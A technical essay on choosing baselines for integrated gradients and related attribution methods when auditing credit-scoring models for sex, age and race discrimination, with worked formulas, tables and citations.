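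On the line between the baseline and the input, s = α and u = α. The slope with respect to sex is 1 − 2u = 1 − 2α, which runs from +1 to −1 and averages 0, so sex gets an attribution of 0. The slope with respect to income is −2s = −2α, which averages −1, so income gets −1. The attributions add up to the correct total of −1. But a woman with the same income would score 0, while this man scores −1. An auditor who relied on the attribution would therefore wrongly report that sex played no part in his low score.

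The problem is not limited to this one man. The next table keeps the same baseline and varies his income.

| Man's income | His score minus a woman's at the same income | Attribution to sex | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

At an income of 0.5, the model treats him exactly as it would treat a woman, but sex gets +0.5. At 0.75 the attribution even has the wrong sign as a description of his own treatment. Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic. Integrated gradients averages the effect of sex over all the incomes between 0 and his own, while the flip test measures it at his income alone. (Baseline Shapley, the form of Shapley–Shubik used for models, gives the same attributions here.)

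Exact cancellation requires the effect of sex to change direction somewhere between the baseline and the person. This can't happen with the lender in the running example, where the slope with respect to sex is 0.5 + u and always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Any man compared with any woman therefore gets an attribution to sex between 0.5 and 1.5. An auditor can check a real model by plotting the slope with respect to sex along the line from the baseline to the person. If the slope never changes sign and isn't zero along the whole line, the attribution to sex can't be zero when the baseline is of the other sex.

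### Values of sex between 0 and 1

The other weakness comes from the line itself. Between a woman (s = 0) and a man (s = 1), integrated gradients measures slopes at s = 0.25, s = 0.5 and so on, although no applicant has such a value. Another invented formula isolates the effect:

F(s, u) = s(1 − s)u.

The score s(1 − s)u is 0 for every woman because s = 0, and for every man because 1 − s = 0, so no real applicant's score depends on sex or anything else. With the same baseline (0, 0) and the same man (1, 1) as before, the slope with respect to sex is (1 − 2s)u, which equals α − 2α² on the line. Its average, 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6, is the attribution to sex. The slope with respect to income is s(1 − s) = α − α², and its average, 1/2 − 1/3 = +1/6, is the attribution to income.

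These attributions violate none of the axioms. Sensitivity (b) would require a zero for sex only if the function ignored s at all real-valued inputs, and this one does not, since it equals 0.25 at s = 0.5 and u = 1. Implementation invariance would require the same attributions as for a formula that always returns 0 only if the two agreed everywhere, and they differ at that same point. Completeness also holds, because −1/6 + 1/6 = 0. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains that baseline Shapley depends only on scores at the corners, where each feature has either its baseline value or the person's, so it gives both features zero here.

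Models that give the same output as each other for every real applicant can still have different attributions. Let s be sex (0 for women, 1 for men) and u be income, scaled from 0 to 1. The formulas s·u, s²·u and min(s, u) all give 0 for women and u for men. With a baseline of zeros, the attribution to sex for a man with an income of 0.8 is 0.4 under s·u, about 0.53 under s²·u and 0 under min(s, u).

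Trained networks can behave this way. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* describes the problem for DNA, which researchers usually feed to networks in one-hot encoding, with a column of 0s and 1s for each of the four bases. The training and test data contain only valid codes, so the network's output for anything in between is arbitrary, and a network can do well on the test data and still have erratic slopes. DNA sequences are not good evidence of how large the effect is for a single sex column in a credit model. The problem disappears if the score is a straight-line function of s at every income, as in the lender's formula, because the scores of real women and men then determine every score in between.

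A lender could also exploit the gap. Adding 16.5 × s(1 − s)u to the formula in the running example would change no applicant's score. But for the man with an income of 0.8 and the baseline woman with the mean income, the extra term adds −1.1 to the attribution to sex and +1.1 to the attribution to income. The attribution to sex falls from 1.1 to 0, and income appears to explain the entire difference of 2.1. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary attributions with hardly any change in the predictions.

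The trick fails if the baseline is a woman with the man's income. Their records differ only in sex, so by completeness the attribution to sex must equal the difference between their scores, 1.3, whatever the model does at s = 0.5. The same kind of baseline also gives the correct attributions of −1 for the high-income man under s(1 − 2u) and 0 under s(1 − s)u.

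## Choosing the baseline for a binary protected attribute

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys "a complete absence of signal". If the baseline scores zero, the attributions add up to the person's own score, so readers can interpret them without thinking about the baseline. The baseline must also lack signal because a slightly altered picture of a microscope, for example, can score zero for "elephant", and the attributions may then reflect oddities of the altered picture. The black image they suggest for photographs meets both conditions, but no value in a column for sex does.

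### Why no value of sex means absence

The advice about the score doesn't determine which sex the baseline should have, because women and men can both score zero. In the running example, a woman with an income of 0.5 scores 0, and so does a man with an income of about 0.17. Suppose an auditor wants to explain the score of 1.9 that the lender gives a man with an income of 0.8. With the woman as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes +1.15 to sex and +0.75 to income. With the low-income man as the baseline, it attributes all 1.9 to income and 0 to sex.

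Aiming for a different score doesn't help. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) say that a baseline lies by definition on the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to the other, and they search for it there. The lender's boundary is its threshold of 1.0, which a woman reaches with an income of 1 and a man with an income of 0.5. For the man with an income of 0.8, the attribution to sex is +1.4 if the baseline is the woman on the boundary and 0 if it is the man on the boundary.

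The requirement that the baseline represent absence is harder to meet. For networks that process text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros, which is not a valid input. They explain that this works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a zero vector comes to represent an unimportant word. Training gives neither value in the column for sex a similar meaning, because both appear throughout the training data.

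Researchers can teach a model to treat a certain input as neutral, but this changes the model. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), the baseline was an empty molecule with all its features at zero. To get a neutral prediction for it, the researchers had to add it to the training data. Of every 99 training examples, 33 were ordinary molecules, 33 were empty molecules labelled positive and 33 were empty molecules labelled negative. The model then gave the empty molecule a prediction of 0.5. A lender could train its model on a neutral code for sex in the same way, but an auditor who did so would be auditing a different model from the one that refused the applicants. (If the application form lets people skip the question, the model may already have a third value. That value means "did not answer", which may itself help to predict repayment.)

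*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) concludes that nobody can know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model. In its tests on several datasets, including one about credit approval, a baseline of zeros generally did worse than one made from the lowest value of each feature, and both were often close to random guessing. For a column coded 0 and 1, these two baselines are the same, since the lowest value is zero. The auditor therefore has to start by deciding whom to compare each applicant with.

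### Six baselines for one woman and one man

For the lender's formula, a short derivation gives the attribution to sex for any baseline. Let s and u be the person's sex and income, and s′ and u′ the baseline's. The slope of the score with respect to sex is 0.5 + u. On the line from the baseline to the person, income moves evenly from u′ to u, so its average is (u + u′)/2 and the average slope is 0.5 + (u + u′)/2. Multiplying by the change in sex gives

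IG_sex = (s − s′)(0.5 + (u + u′)/2).

The baseline's sex appears only in the first factor and its income only in the second. For a person with an income of 0.8 and a baseline with the mean income of 0.4, the second factor is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

The table applies the formula to a woman and a man who both have an income of 0.8. The same-person baseline differs from the person only in sex, so its income is also 0.8 and the second factor becomes 1.3.

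| Baseline's sex | Baseline's income | Attribution to sex, woman | Attribution to sex, man | Man minus woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a woman (s′ = 0) | 0.4 | 0 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| Always a man (s′ = 1) | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Midpoint (s′ = 0.5) | 0.4 | −0.55 | +0.55 | 1.1 |
| Share of men (s′ = 0.6) | 0.4 | −0.66 | +0.44 | 1.1 |
| Opposite value | 0.4 | −1.1 | +1.1 | 2.2 |
| Same person, other sex | 0.8 | −1.3 | +1.3 | 2.6 |

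All twelve attributions are correct for their baselines. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or present the resulting attribution as the only correct one. In an audit report that doesn't state a baseline, "the attribution to sex" could mean any of the figures in the woman's column, from 0 to −1.3.

### Always a woman or always a man

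If the baseline is a woman with the mean income, the man's attribution of +1.1 for sex measures how much of the difference between his score and the baseline's comes from his sex. The woman's attribution of 0 doesn't show whether the model penalizes women, because it would also be 0 if the model took 10 points off every woman's score.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates the same problem with a medical model. A blood sugar level of 0 would put a patient in mortal danger, but with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes none of the patient's predicted risk to blood sugar, because the patient's value equals the baseline's. In images, the method likewise gives no attribution to pixels that match the baseline's colour.

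With a baseline of zero, the sex coded as 0 gets zero attribution for sex, and which sex that is may depend only on how a programmer coded the column. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) found that the baseline can significantly alter attributions on tabular data, but that people often use simple baselines such as a vector of zeros.

Shifting the inputs can change the attributions even when every prediction stays the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) compared two networks that recognise handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1. The other took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and its internal constants were adjusted to keep its outputs the same. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different attributions for the two networks. The same shift in the lender's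 data would code women as −1 and men as 0, so a baseline of zero would represent a man instead of a woman.

Standardising the data changes what a baseline of zero represents. Many developers subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation before training. With 60% men, the sex column then has the value −1.22 for women and +0.82 for men, and zero stands for the average, which was 0.6 on the old scale. An auditor who keeps the software's default baseline of zero therefore unintentionally moves from the table's first row to its fourth. If a developer instead codes women as −1 and men as +1, zero is the midpoint.

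Kindermans and colleagues got identical attributions for both networks when they used the lowest pixel value in the data as the baseline, because that value shifted with the images. For tabular data, it is safer to define the baseline in words, such as "a man on the mean income", and then prepare that record in the same way as the applicants' records.

A fixed baseline is a good choice when the audit concerns one group. If women complain that the lender gives them lower scores because of their sex, the auditor can use a man as the baseline and report only the women's attributions to sex. Every woman is compared with the same baseline, so differences between the women's attributions reflect their own records. The report should leave out the men's attributions to sex, or at least note that they are zero by construction because the men and the baseline have the same value for sex.

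### Values between woman and man

With the midpoint as the baseline, neither group gets an attribution of zero for sex, and swapping the codes for women and men doesn't change the attributions. But the woman's −0.55 compares her with a point halfway between the sexes and is only half the difference between her and a man, so a reader who takes it for the full effect of being a woman will underestimate that effect. The midpoint also relies on the model's behaviour at values of sex that no applicant has. It is useful when an auditor needs one neutral baseline for everybody and intends to report the difference between the groups, which is 1.1 here, as it is for any shared baseline.

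Using the share of men as the baseline treats sex like any other column by setting it to its mean. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tried this on simulated data with a yes/no feature that was "yes" in 40% of cases, where a "yes" added exactly 1 to the outcome. If a network learns this effect perfectly, a baseline of zeros gives the feature an attribution of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", while the mean baseline gives +0.6 and −0.4. They explain that the zero baseline measures the feature's own contribution, whereas the mean baseline measures the difference between that contribution and the average one. They warn that a feature that looks important under one baseline can look irrelevant under another.

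For the lender, the woman's −0.66 therefore shows how much her sex lowered her score compared with the average applicant in a pool that is 60% male. If the lender advertises on a football website, the share of men might rise to 90% while the mean income stays at 0.4. The woman's attribution would then change to −0.99 and the man's would shrink to +0.11, even though the model and both applicants are the same as before.

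In the original pool, the attribution to sex is 1.5 times as large in magnitude for the woman as for the man (0.66 against 0.44) because there are 1.5 times as many men as women among the applicants (60 to 40). This difference is easy to misread as evidence that sex matters more for the woman.

The mean is a reasonable baseline when the question is about the average applicant, for example when a lender has to explain why someone scored below average. An auditor can also avoid the fractional value by computing attributions from a female and a male baseline and averaging them with weights of 40% and 60%. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a general version of this method that draws its baselines from the training data. With the baseline income kept at 0.4, averaging gives the same attributions for the lender's formula as the mean baseline, −0.66 and +0.44. The two methods could give different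 results for a model that behaves oddly between 0 and 1.

### The opposite value

An opposite-value baseline switches the person's sex and sets the other features to reference values, here the mean income. The woman is therefore compared with a man on the mean income, and the man with a woman on the mean income. Chang and Shokri used this type of baseline for binary sex. It shows how much of the difference in the classifier's output between an applicant and a typical member of the other sex comes from sex.

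The main advantage of giving each person a baseline of the opposite sex is that nobody's attribution for sex is zero by construction. The baseline and the input both have a value of sex that occurs in the data, and each person's attribution reflects the full change from one sex to the other.

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss a similar baseline for images, which makes every pixel as different as possible from the original. It removes the blindness, but they object that it doesn't represent missing information, because it contains a lot of information about the original image. A baseline set to the opposite sex likewise reveals the applicant's sex. This matters little in an audit of disparate treatment, because the auditor wants to compare a woman with a man, and no baseline without information about sex was available anyway.

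The more serious problems arise when auditors compare the two groups. The attribution is the average slope multiplied by −1 for a woman and by +1 for a man. If the slope is positive everywhere, every woman gets a negative attribution and every man a positive one, however small the slope is. Suppose another lender's formula adds only 0.001 for men. Every woman would get −0.001 and every man +0.001, so a chart of the signs would show a perfect split between the sexes, although being male raises an applicant's odds by only a tenth of one per cent. The direction of the split does show which sex the model favours, but the auditor has to look at the sizes to see whether the effect matters. (The midpoint and the share of men force opposite signs in the same way.)

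The opposite-value baseline also doubles the gap between the groups' attributions, from 1.1 with any shared baseline to 2.2. The woman's attribution is −1.1 relative to a man, and the man's is +1.1 relative to a woman. Both measure the same difference in treatment, so subtracting one from the other counts it twice.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, explain where such extra amounts come from. When two people have different baselines, the difference between their attributions includes a term for the difference between the baselines, which is unrelated to how the model treats the two people. They derive this for features other than the protected attribute and recommend using one baseline for both members of a pair. The same algebra applies to sex. The two baselines differ by 1 in the sex column and the average slope is 1.1, so the extra term is 1.1.

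An opposite-value baseline also affects the totals. The man's attributions for sex and income add up to 2.1 and the woman's to −0.1, a difference of 2.2, but their scores differ by only 1.3. The remaining 0.9 is the difference between the two baselines' scores. An opposite-value baseline is therefore best for describing individuals in both groups one at a time, but the auditor should switch to a shared baseline to report a gap between the groups.

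### The same person with the other sex

The same-person baseline changes only the applicant's sex. The attribution to sex is −1.3 for the woman with an income of 0.8 and +1.3 for the man, which matches the flip test in size but not in sign. Flipping the woman's record raises her score by 1.3, whereas her attribution is her actual score minus the score she would have as a man. As with the opposite-value baseline, subtracting the woman's attribution from the man's would count the difference twice.

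With this baseline, the auditor doesn't need gradients. By completeness, the attribution to sex equals the whole difference in score, 0.6 − 1.9 = −1.3, which the auditor can compute by running the model twice and subtracting. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would require 50 gradient evaluations and, for most networks, would only approximate this difference. Subtraction also works for random forests and other models without usable gradients.

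The same-person baseline is the best of the six for testing whether sex itself changed an applicant's score. It matches the working test of disparate treatment, and it does not require the auditor to choose a reference income. The choice of reference income can give the attribution the wrong sign, as it did for the man with an income of 0.75 under the formula s(1 − 2u).

Popoola and Sheppard object to changing only the protected attribute, because the result may be a kind of person who rarely or never exists. Their examples include postcodes that correlate with race and types of work done mostly by one sex. If a woman's record shows maternity leave, changing only her sex creates a record of a man who took maternity leave. The model may have seen no such record in training, so its score for him could be almost anything.

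To avoid this, they pair each person with a real member of the other group who has similar finances and the same repayment outcome. An auditor could use such a match as the baseline. Suppose the closest match for the woman with an income of 0.8 is a man with an income of 0.75 and a score of 1.75. Her score is 1.15 lower, and integrated gradients attributes −1.275 to sex and +0.125 to income. The attribution to sex is close to the −1.3 from the flip test. With more features, the match would usually be less close, and differences in postcode or occupation would also receive some of the attribution.

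The objection matters more for some records than for others. Many men could have an income of 0.8, so flipping the woman's sex in the lender's two-column data produces a plausible record. In a larger dataset, the auditor can check whether any real applicants resemble the flipped record before relying on its score.

### What integrated gradients can still add

With the same-person baseline, income gets an attribution of 0 for everyone, even though it has a large effect on the lender's scores. Integrated gradients becomes useful when two records differ in several ways and the question is how much each difference contributed.

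Suppose the refused woman asks why the lender accepted a man who earns less than she does. He has an income of 0.5 and scores 1.0, the threshold, while she has an income of 0.8 and scores 0.6. With him as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes +0.75 to her higher income and −1.15 to her sex, which add up to the −0.4 difference between their scores. A flip test can't produce this breakdown because it doesn't compare her with him.

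She would gain 1.3 if the lender treated her as a man. The attribution of −1.15 differs because it averages the effect of sex over the incomes between his and hers, which hides the interaction between sex and income. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features. Two flip tests reveal the interaction, since changing sex is worth 1.0 at his income and 1.3 at hers.

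## Choosing the baseline for continuous and categorical features

An auditor who compares a woman with a baseline man also has to choose the man's income. In the table, the woman has an income of 0.8 and an opposite-value baseline, and only the baseline man's income varies.

| Baseline man's income | Attribution to sex | Attribution to income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| 0.4 | −1.1 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
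| 0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| 1.0 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1.9 |

The attribution to sex changes because of the interaction term s·u. Integrated gradients averages the slope with respect to sex, 0.5 + u, over the incomes between the baseline man's and the woman's, so a richer baseline man makes the average larger. Without the interaction, the slope would be 0.5 everywhere and her attribution to sex would be −0.5 in every row. An auditor can therefore test for an interaction by changing only the baseline's income. If the attribution to sex changes, the effect of sex on the score depends on income.

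The third row is the same-person baseline, which is still the best choice for testing whether sex changed her score. The choice of baseline income matters when the auditor also wants to know how much income contributed.

### Zero, the mean and the median

Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines: a vector of zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data, and an input suited to the type of data, such as a blurred image. Zero is the most common default. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on small models with known answers, uses zero because people typically consider it neutral.

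Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend zero as the baseline for images. They argue that people and models both process an image from its pixel values, which implicitly start from 0. They concede that a black image doesn't produce a zero output, since an object-detection model still returns boxes and class scores for it. Their argument suits income better than sex or race, because an income of 0 actually means having no income.

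Even for income, one drawback of a zero baseline is that integrated gradients attributes nothing to a value that matches the baseline. If the lender refuses an unemployed man, the method attributes none of the refusal to his lack of income. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure in medicine. In pressure recordings from the oesophagus, disease can appear as an absence of normal pressure, so a baseline of zeros matches the diseased region and hides it.

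The other drawback is that the meaning of zero depends on how the developer prepared the column. Standardising changes it, but so do other steps. If the model's input is the logarithm of income in euros, zero stands for an income of one euro.

A mean baseline avoids the extreme comparison with a man who has no income, but it also depends on the scale. For two applicants who earn €20,000 and €80,000, the mean is €50,000. If the model uses log income, the mean of the logs corresponds to only €40,000.

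A few very high incomes can pull the mean well above what most applicants earn, but they have little effect on the median. Suppose the lender's median income is 0.3. With a man on that income as the baseline, the woman's attribution for sex is −1.05, close to the −1.1 she gets with a man on the mean income. Using the median has a larger effect if the auditor applies it to every column. With 60% men, the median of the sex column is 1, so the baseline is a man and every man gets zero for sex. If women became the majority, the baseline would switch to a woman and every woman would get zero instead.

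### A baseline with a neutral score

Another approach is to choose the baseline by its score. Morasso and colleagues say the baseline should lie on the decision boundary, fall within the range of the data and be as close as possible to the person's own feature values. Geiger and colleagues set nearly the same conditions for medical images. Their baseline should have a near-neutral score, look plausible and be close to the patient's own image. For a scan, such a baseline helps to show which region made the model detect disease.

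The conditions work badly for sex. The woman with an income of 0.8 scores 0.6, and the lender's decision boundary is a score of 1.0. If the auditor treats both columns as ordinary numbers, the closest point on the boundary has s ≈ 0.09 and u ≈ 0.93, which describes someone 9% male who earns more than she does. With this baseline, sex gets an attribution of −0.13 and income gets −0.27. If the auditor restricts sex to 0 or 1, the closest point is a woman with an income of 1, and sex gets 0, even though a man with an income of 0.8 would score 1.3 more than the woman with that income. In these units, raising her income is a shorter move to the boundary than changing her sex, so a search for the closest baseline tends to keep her sex the same.

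Morasso and colleagues consider it an advantage that the closest boundary point gives every feature a positive attribution towards the predicted class. In an audit, all-positive attributions could hide the most interesting result. With a man on the mean income as the baseline, the woman's attributions are +1.0 for income and −1.1 for sex. The opposite signs show that her sex cancelled out the benefit of her higher income.

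Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define neutrality by the model's output instead of choosing a baseline input. Their method alters an image step by step until the model gives every class about the same probability. Applied to the lender without the smoothing they use for images, the method would start from the woman's record and lower both columns until her score reached 0, ending with an income of about 0.57 and a value for sex of about −0.14, which is beyond "woman" on the scale. Sex would then get an attribution of about +0.16, as if being a woman had raised her score. A baseline that gives an even prediction may therefore not have a sensible value for sex.

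### The mean person may not exist

An input made of column means does not match any applicant's record. It has 0.6 for sex, and in a larger dataset it might also have 1.7 for number of children and 0.3 for having a mortgage.

Even for a single feature such as income, the mean can be a value that no applicant has. Suppose half the applicants are students with almost no income and half are professionals with incomes around 0.8. The mean is about 0.4, but nobody earns that. The training data therefore provide little information about how the model should score an income of 0.4, and a neural network might behave oddly there. Attributions measured from that baseline would partly reflect this odd behavior.

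The score of the mean person also differs from the mean score if the model has interactions or curves. Suppose the lender's male applicants have a mean income of 0.5 and its female applicants 0.25. With 60% men, the overall mean is 0.4, as before. The average man scores 1.0 and the average woman −0.5, so the mean score is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.40. But the mean person, with s = 0.6 and u = 0.4, scores 0.34 under the formula. An auditor who says that a woman's attributions explain her score "compared with the average applicant" should therefore specify whether the comparison is with the mean person's score or the mean score.

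Using a real applicant as the baseline avoids the problem, but the result then depends on which applicant the auditor picks. For the woman with an income of 0.8, the matched man with an income of 0.75 gave an attribution of −1.275 to sex, and a man with an income of 0.9 would give −1.35. These results are close because both men's incomes are close to hers. A man chosen at random could give anything from −0.9 to −1.4.

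### Expected gradients: averaging over real people

Instead of relying on one person, the auditor can compute integrated gradients from many real baselines and average the results. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) calls this method expected gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = the average of IGᵢ(x, x′) over baselines x′ drawn from the data.

The method satisfies the same axioms as integrated gradients, but completeness now means that the attributions add up to the person's score minus the mean score of the baselines.

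For the woman with an income of 0.8, the calculation has two parts.

- The 40% of baselines who are women have the same sex as she does, so each gives 0 for sex.
- The 60% who are men have a mean income of 0.5. On average they give −(0.5 + (0.8 + 0.5)/2) = −1.15.

The overall average is 0.6 × (−1.15) = −0.69, compared with −0.66 for the single mean input. The two differ because the mean input combines the share of men with the average income of all applicants, 0.4, whereas the men in the data earn 0.5. Expected gradients therefore reflects the relationship between sex and income in the data.

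Her attribution to income is +0.89. The sum is +0.20, which equals her score of 0.6 minus the mean score of 0.40.

The result of −0.69 still isn't the effect of being a woman rather than a man, because two fifths of the comparisons are with other women. If the auditor draws baselines only from the men, she gets −1.15. (Separate reference groups for women and men cause further difficulties when the purpose is to compare the groups.)

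Sampling adds noise. Suppose for simplicity that every man earns 0.5, so that each random baseline gives the woman either 0 or −1.15. The average over 50 random baselines will typically be off by about 0.08, which is more than the 0.03 difference between expected gradients and the mean input. The auditor can remove this error by drawing exactly 30 men and 20 women, or by using the whole applicant file if it is small enough.

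The amount of computation rises with the number of baselines. An audit of 1,000 applicants with 50 steps each needs 50,000 gradient evaluations for one baseline and 10 million for 200. This is easily manageable for a model with a few dozen columns, but it is a serious burden when developers compute attributions repeatedly during training. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that training using expected gradients with 32 reference samples took about 130 times as long as training using a method that needs only one gradient, although more samples improved the results.

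The auditor also has to decide which people to draw the baseline from. The same choice arises in SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values by filling in missing features from a set of background records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background dataset changes the distribution that the method tries to approximate. If two analyses disagree because they use different backgrounds, more computation can't settle the disagreement, since they measure different things.

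*RelShap* (2026) reports that using the training data or the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference as long as the two have similar distributions. It also cites earlier work in which a skewed or deliberately manipulated background substantially distorted the explanations. The lender could exploit this by giving the auditor a background file in which 90% of the people are women. If the men in it still earn 0.5 on average, the woman's attribution to sex shrinks from −0.69 to −0.115. The auditor should therefore draw the baselines independently and report how many people of each sex they include.

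Expected gradients uses real people's data as baselines but still follows straight lines between data points, so it also depends on how the model behaves at values of sex between 0 and 1.

### Age as a protected attribute

Age has no opposite value, so the auditor has to choose a comparison age. Suppose a lender's formula includes the term

−(age − 45)²/400,

and age appears nowhere else. The term is 0 at 45 and falls on both sides, so the lender favours middle-aged applicants. For a 65-year-old it is −20²/400 = −1. Since age doesn't interact with anything, the attribution to age is simply this value minus the value at the baseline age.

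| Baseline age | Age term at the baseline | 65-year-old's attribution to age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.06 | +4.06 |
| 25 | −1 | 0 |
| 35 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 45 | 0 | −1 |
| 55 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 75 | −2.25 | +1.25 |

With a baseline of 25, the slope with respect to age runs from +0.1 at 25 to −0.1 at 65 and averages zero, so the attribution is 0. This is correct, because the lender treats 65-year-olds and 25-year-olds alike. But it treats both worse than 45-year-olds, which an auditor who used only the younger baseline would miss. If the auditor leaves the software's default baseline of zero on a column of unscaled ages, the 65-year-old is compared with a newborn and gets a large positive attribution (first row).

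The baseline should match the group that the complaint says is favored. If older applicants say that the lender prefers the middle-aged, the baseline should be 45, while 25 is more appropriate if they say that it prefers the young. A safer method is to take one applicant's record and plot the score at every age from, say, 18 to 90, changing only the age. This extends the flip test to a continuous attribute, and it works even if age interacts with other features.

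The gap between a mean input and expected gradients can be much larger for age than it was for sex. Suppose the applicants have a mean age of 45 and a standard deviation of 12 years. With the mean input as the baseline, the 65-year-old's attribution for age is −1. The average age term among the applicants is −12²/400 = −0.36, so expected gradients gives −1 + 0.36 = −0.64. The results differ because the lender likes the mean age best and most applicants are some distance from it.

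In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) train classifiers to rely less on features that a person can't change, and use integrated gradients to check whether this worked. The protected feature is age in all their real tabular datasets, which include credit data. They draw the baseline from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1.

If the ages above were standardised, that range would cover ages 33 to 57. The 65-year-old's attribution would fall between −0.64 and −1, depending on the draw. This may be acceptable for Altmeyer and colleagues, who compare the average sensitivity of two differently trained models. They also rescale the attributions to between 0 and 1, because raw values are hard to compare between models. An auditor should keep the raw values, because rescaling removes the zero point and the log-odds units, so the auditor can no longer tell whether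 age helped or harmed a particular person.

### Race and other categories

Developers often encode race as one-hot columns, one for each group. Suppose a lender's score includes three such columns with weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0, and the groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of applicants. A person in the second group has the values (0, 1, 0) in these columns.

Three obvious baselines are zeros in every column, a member of the first group (1, 0, 0), and the shares of the groups (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). In a weighted sum, each column's attribution is its weight times its change from the baseline. With the shares as the baseline and a member of the second group (0, 1, 0) as the input, the first column gets (0 − 0.6) × 0.3 = −0.18 and the second gets (1 − 0.3) × (−0.2) = −0.14, for a total of −0.32.

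Suppose the developer adds 0.2 to the weight on each of these columns and subtracts 0.2 from the formula's constant term. Every applicant has a 1 in exactly one of the columns, so the two changes cancel and all scores stay the same.

| Weights | Baseline | First column | Second column | Third column | Race in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.2, 0 | All zeros | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3, −0.2, 0 | First group | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
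| 0.3, −0.2, 0 | Group shares | −0.18 | −0.14 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.2 | All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.2 | First group | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.2 | Group shares | −0.30 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.32 |

With the all-zero baseline, the attribution to race goes from −0.2 to 0 although the lender treats everyone as before. The record (0, 0, 0) belongs to no group, so no applicant has it. The change in weights lowers this record's score by 0.2, which raises the attribution by the same amount. The other two baselines avoid this problem because their race columns add up to 1, like those of a real person. Adding any constant c to all the race weights therefore changes the total attribution to race by c × (1 − 1) = 0.

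Both sets of weights fit the training data equally well, so the developer can't use the data to determine which set is right. The weights a model ends up with may depend on where training started or on a penalty for large weights. An all-zero baseline for one-hot columns is therefore close to meaningless for an audit.

Some developers avoid this ambiguity by dropping one column of the one-hot encoding, so that all zeros represents a person from the dropped group. The result then depends on which group is dropped. The person in the second group gets an attribution of −0.5 if it is the first group and −0.2 if it is the third. Using column medians as the baseline can also produce a record that belongs to no group. If all three columns are kept and the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of applicants, every column has a median of 0.

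The table also shows why the auditor should add up the columns. When the first group is the baseline, the person's columns get −0.3 and −0.2 under one set of weights and −0.5 and 0 under the other, but the total is −0.5 under both. Only the total describes how the lender treats people. A single column can't change on its own, since a person who leaves one group has to join another. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* combines attributions in a similar way, adding each atom's own attribution to half the attribution of every pair of atoms it belongs to.

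The auditor has to keep the signs when adding up the attributions for the race columns. For someone in the third group, with the group shares as the baseline, the columns get −0.18, +0.06 and 0 under the original weights, and −0.30, 0 and +0.18 under the new ones. Both sets add up to −0.12. Adding absolute values instead would make race appear twice as important under the new weights, 0.48 against 0.24.

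Race has no single opposite value if there are more than two groups, so it is best to report each comparison separately. The person in the second group loses 0.5 compared with the first group and 0.2 compared with the third. Using the group shares as the baseline gives −0.32, which is the average of these two losses and a zero for the 30% of applicants in the person's own group. This average loss is smaller than the loss relative to the largest group, and would shrink if more people from the second group applied.

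With a neural network, the line from one group's encoding to another's also passes through mixtures such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), on which the network never trained. If the two records differ only in race, completeness still guarantees that the attributions sum to the actual difference in score, but it does not guarantee that the attribution to any single column matches such a difference.

Numbering the groups 1, 2 and 3 in a single column is worse. Haug and colleagues note that a value of 0 in such a column doesn't mean the information is missing. The mean isn't helpful either. With the shares above, it is 1.5, halfway between the first and second groups, but only because of the arbitrary order in which the groups are numbered.

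### How much the baseline matters in experiments

Most measurements of baseline sensitivity come from images. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested its own variant of integrated gradients with three simple baselines and found only small differences on one measure of attribution quality. On one network, the measure was 0.891 with a baseline of zeros and 0.896 with either the mean or the median colour. On another, it was 0.661 with zeros and 0.682 with the other two. The effects varied across networks without a consistent pattern.

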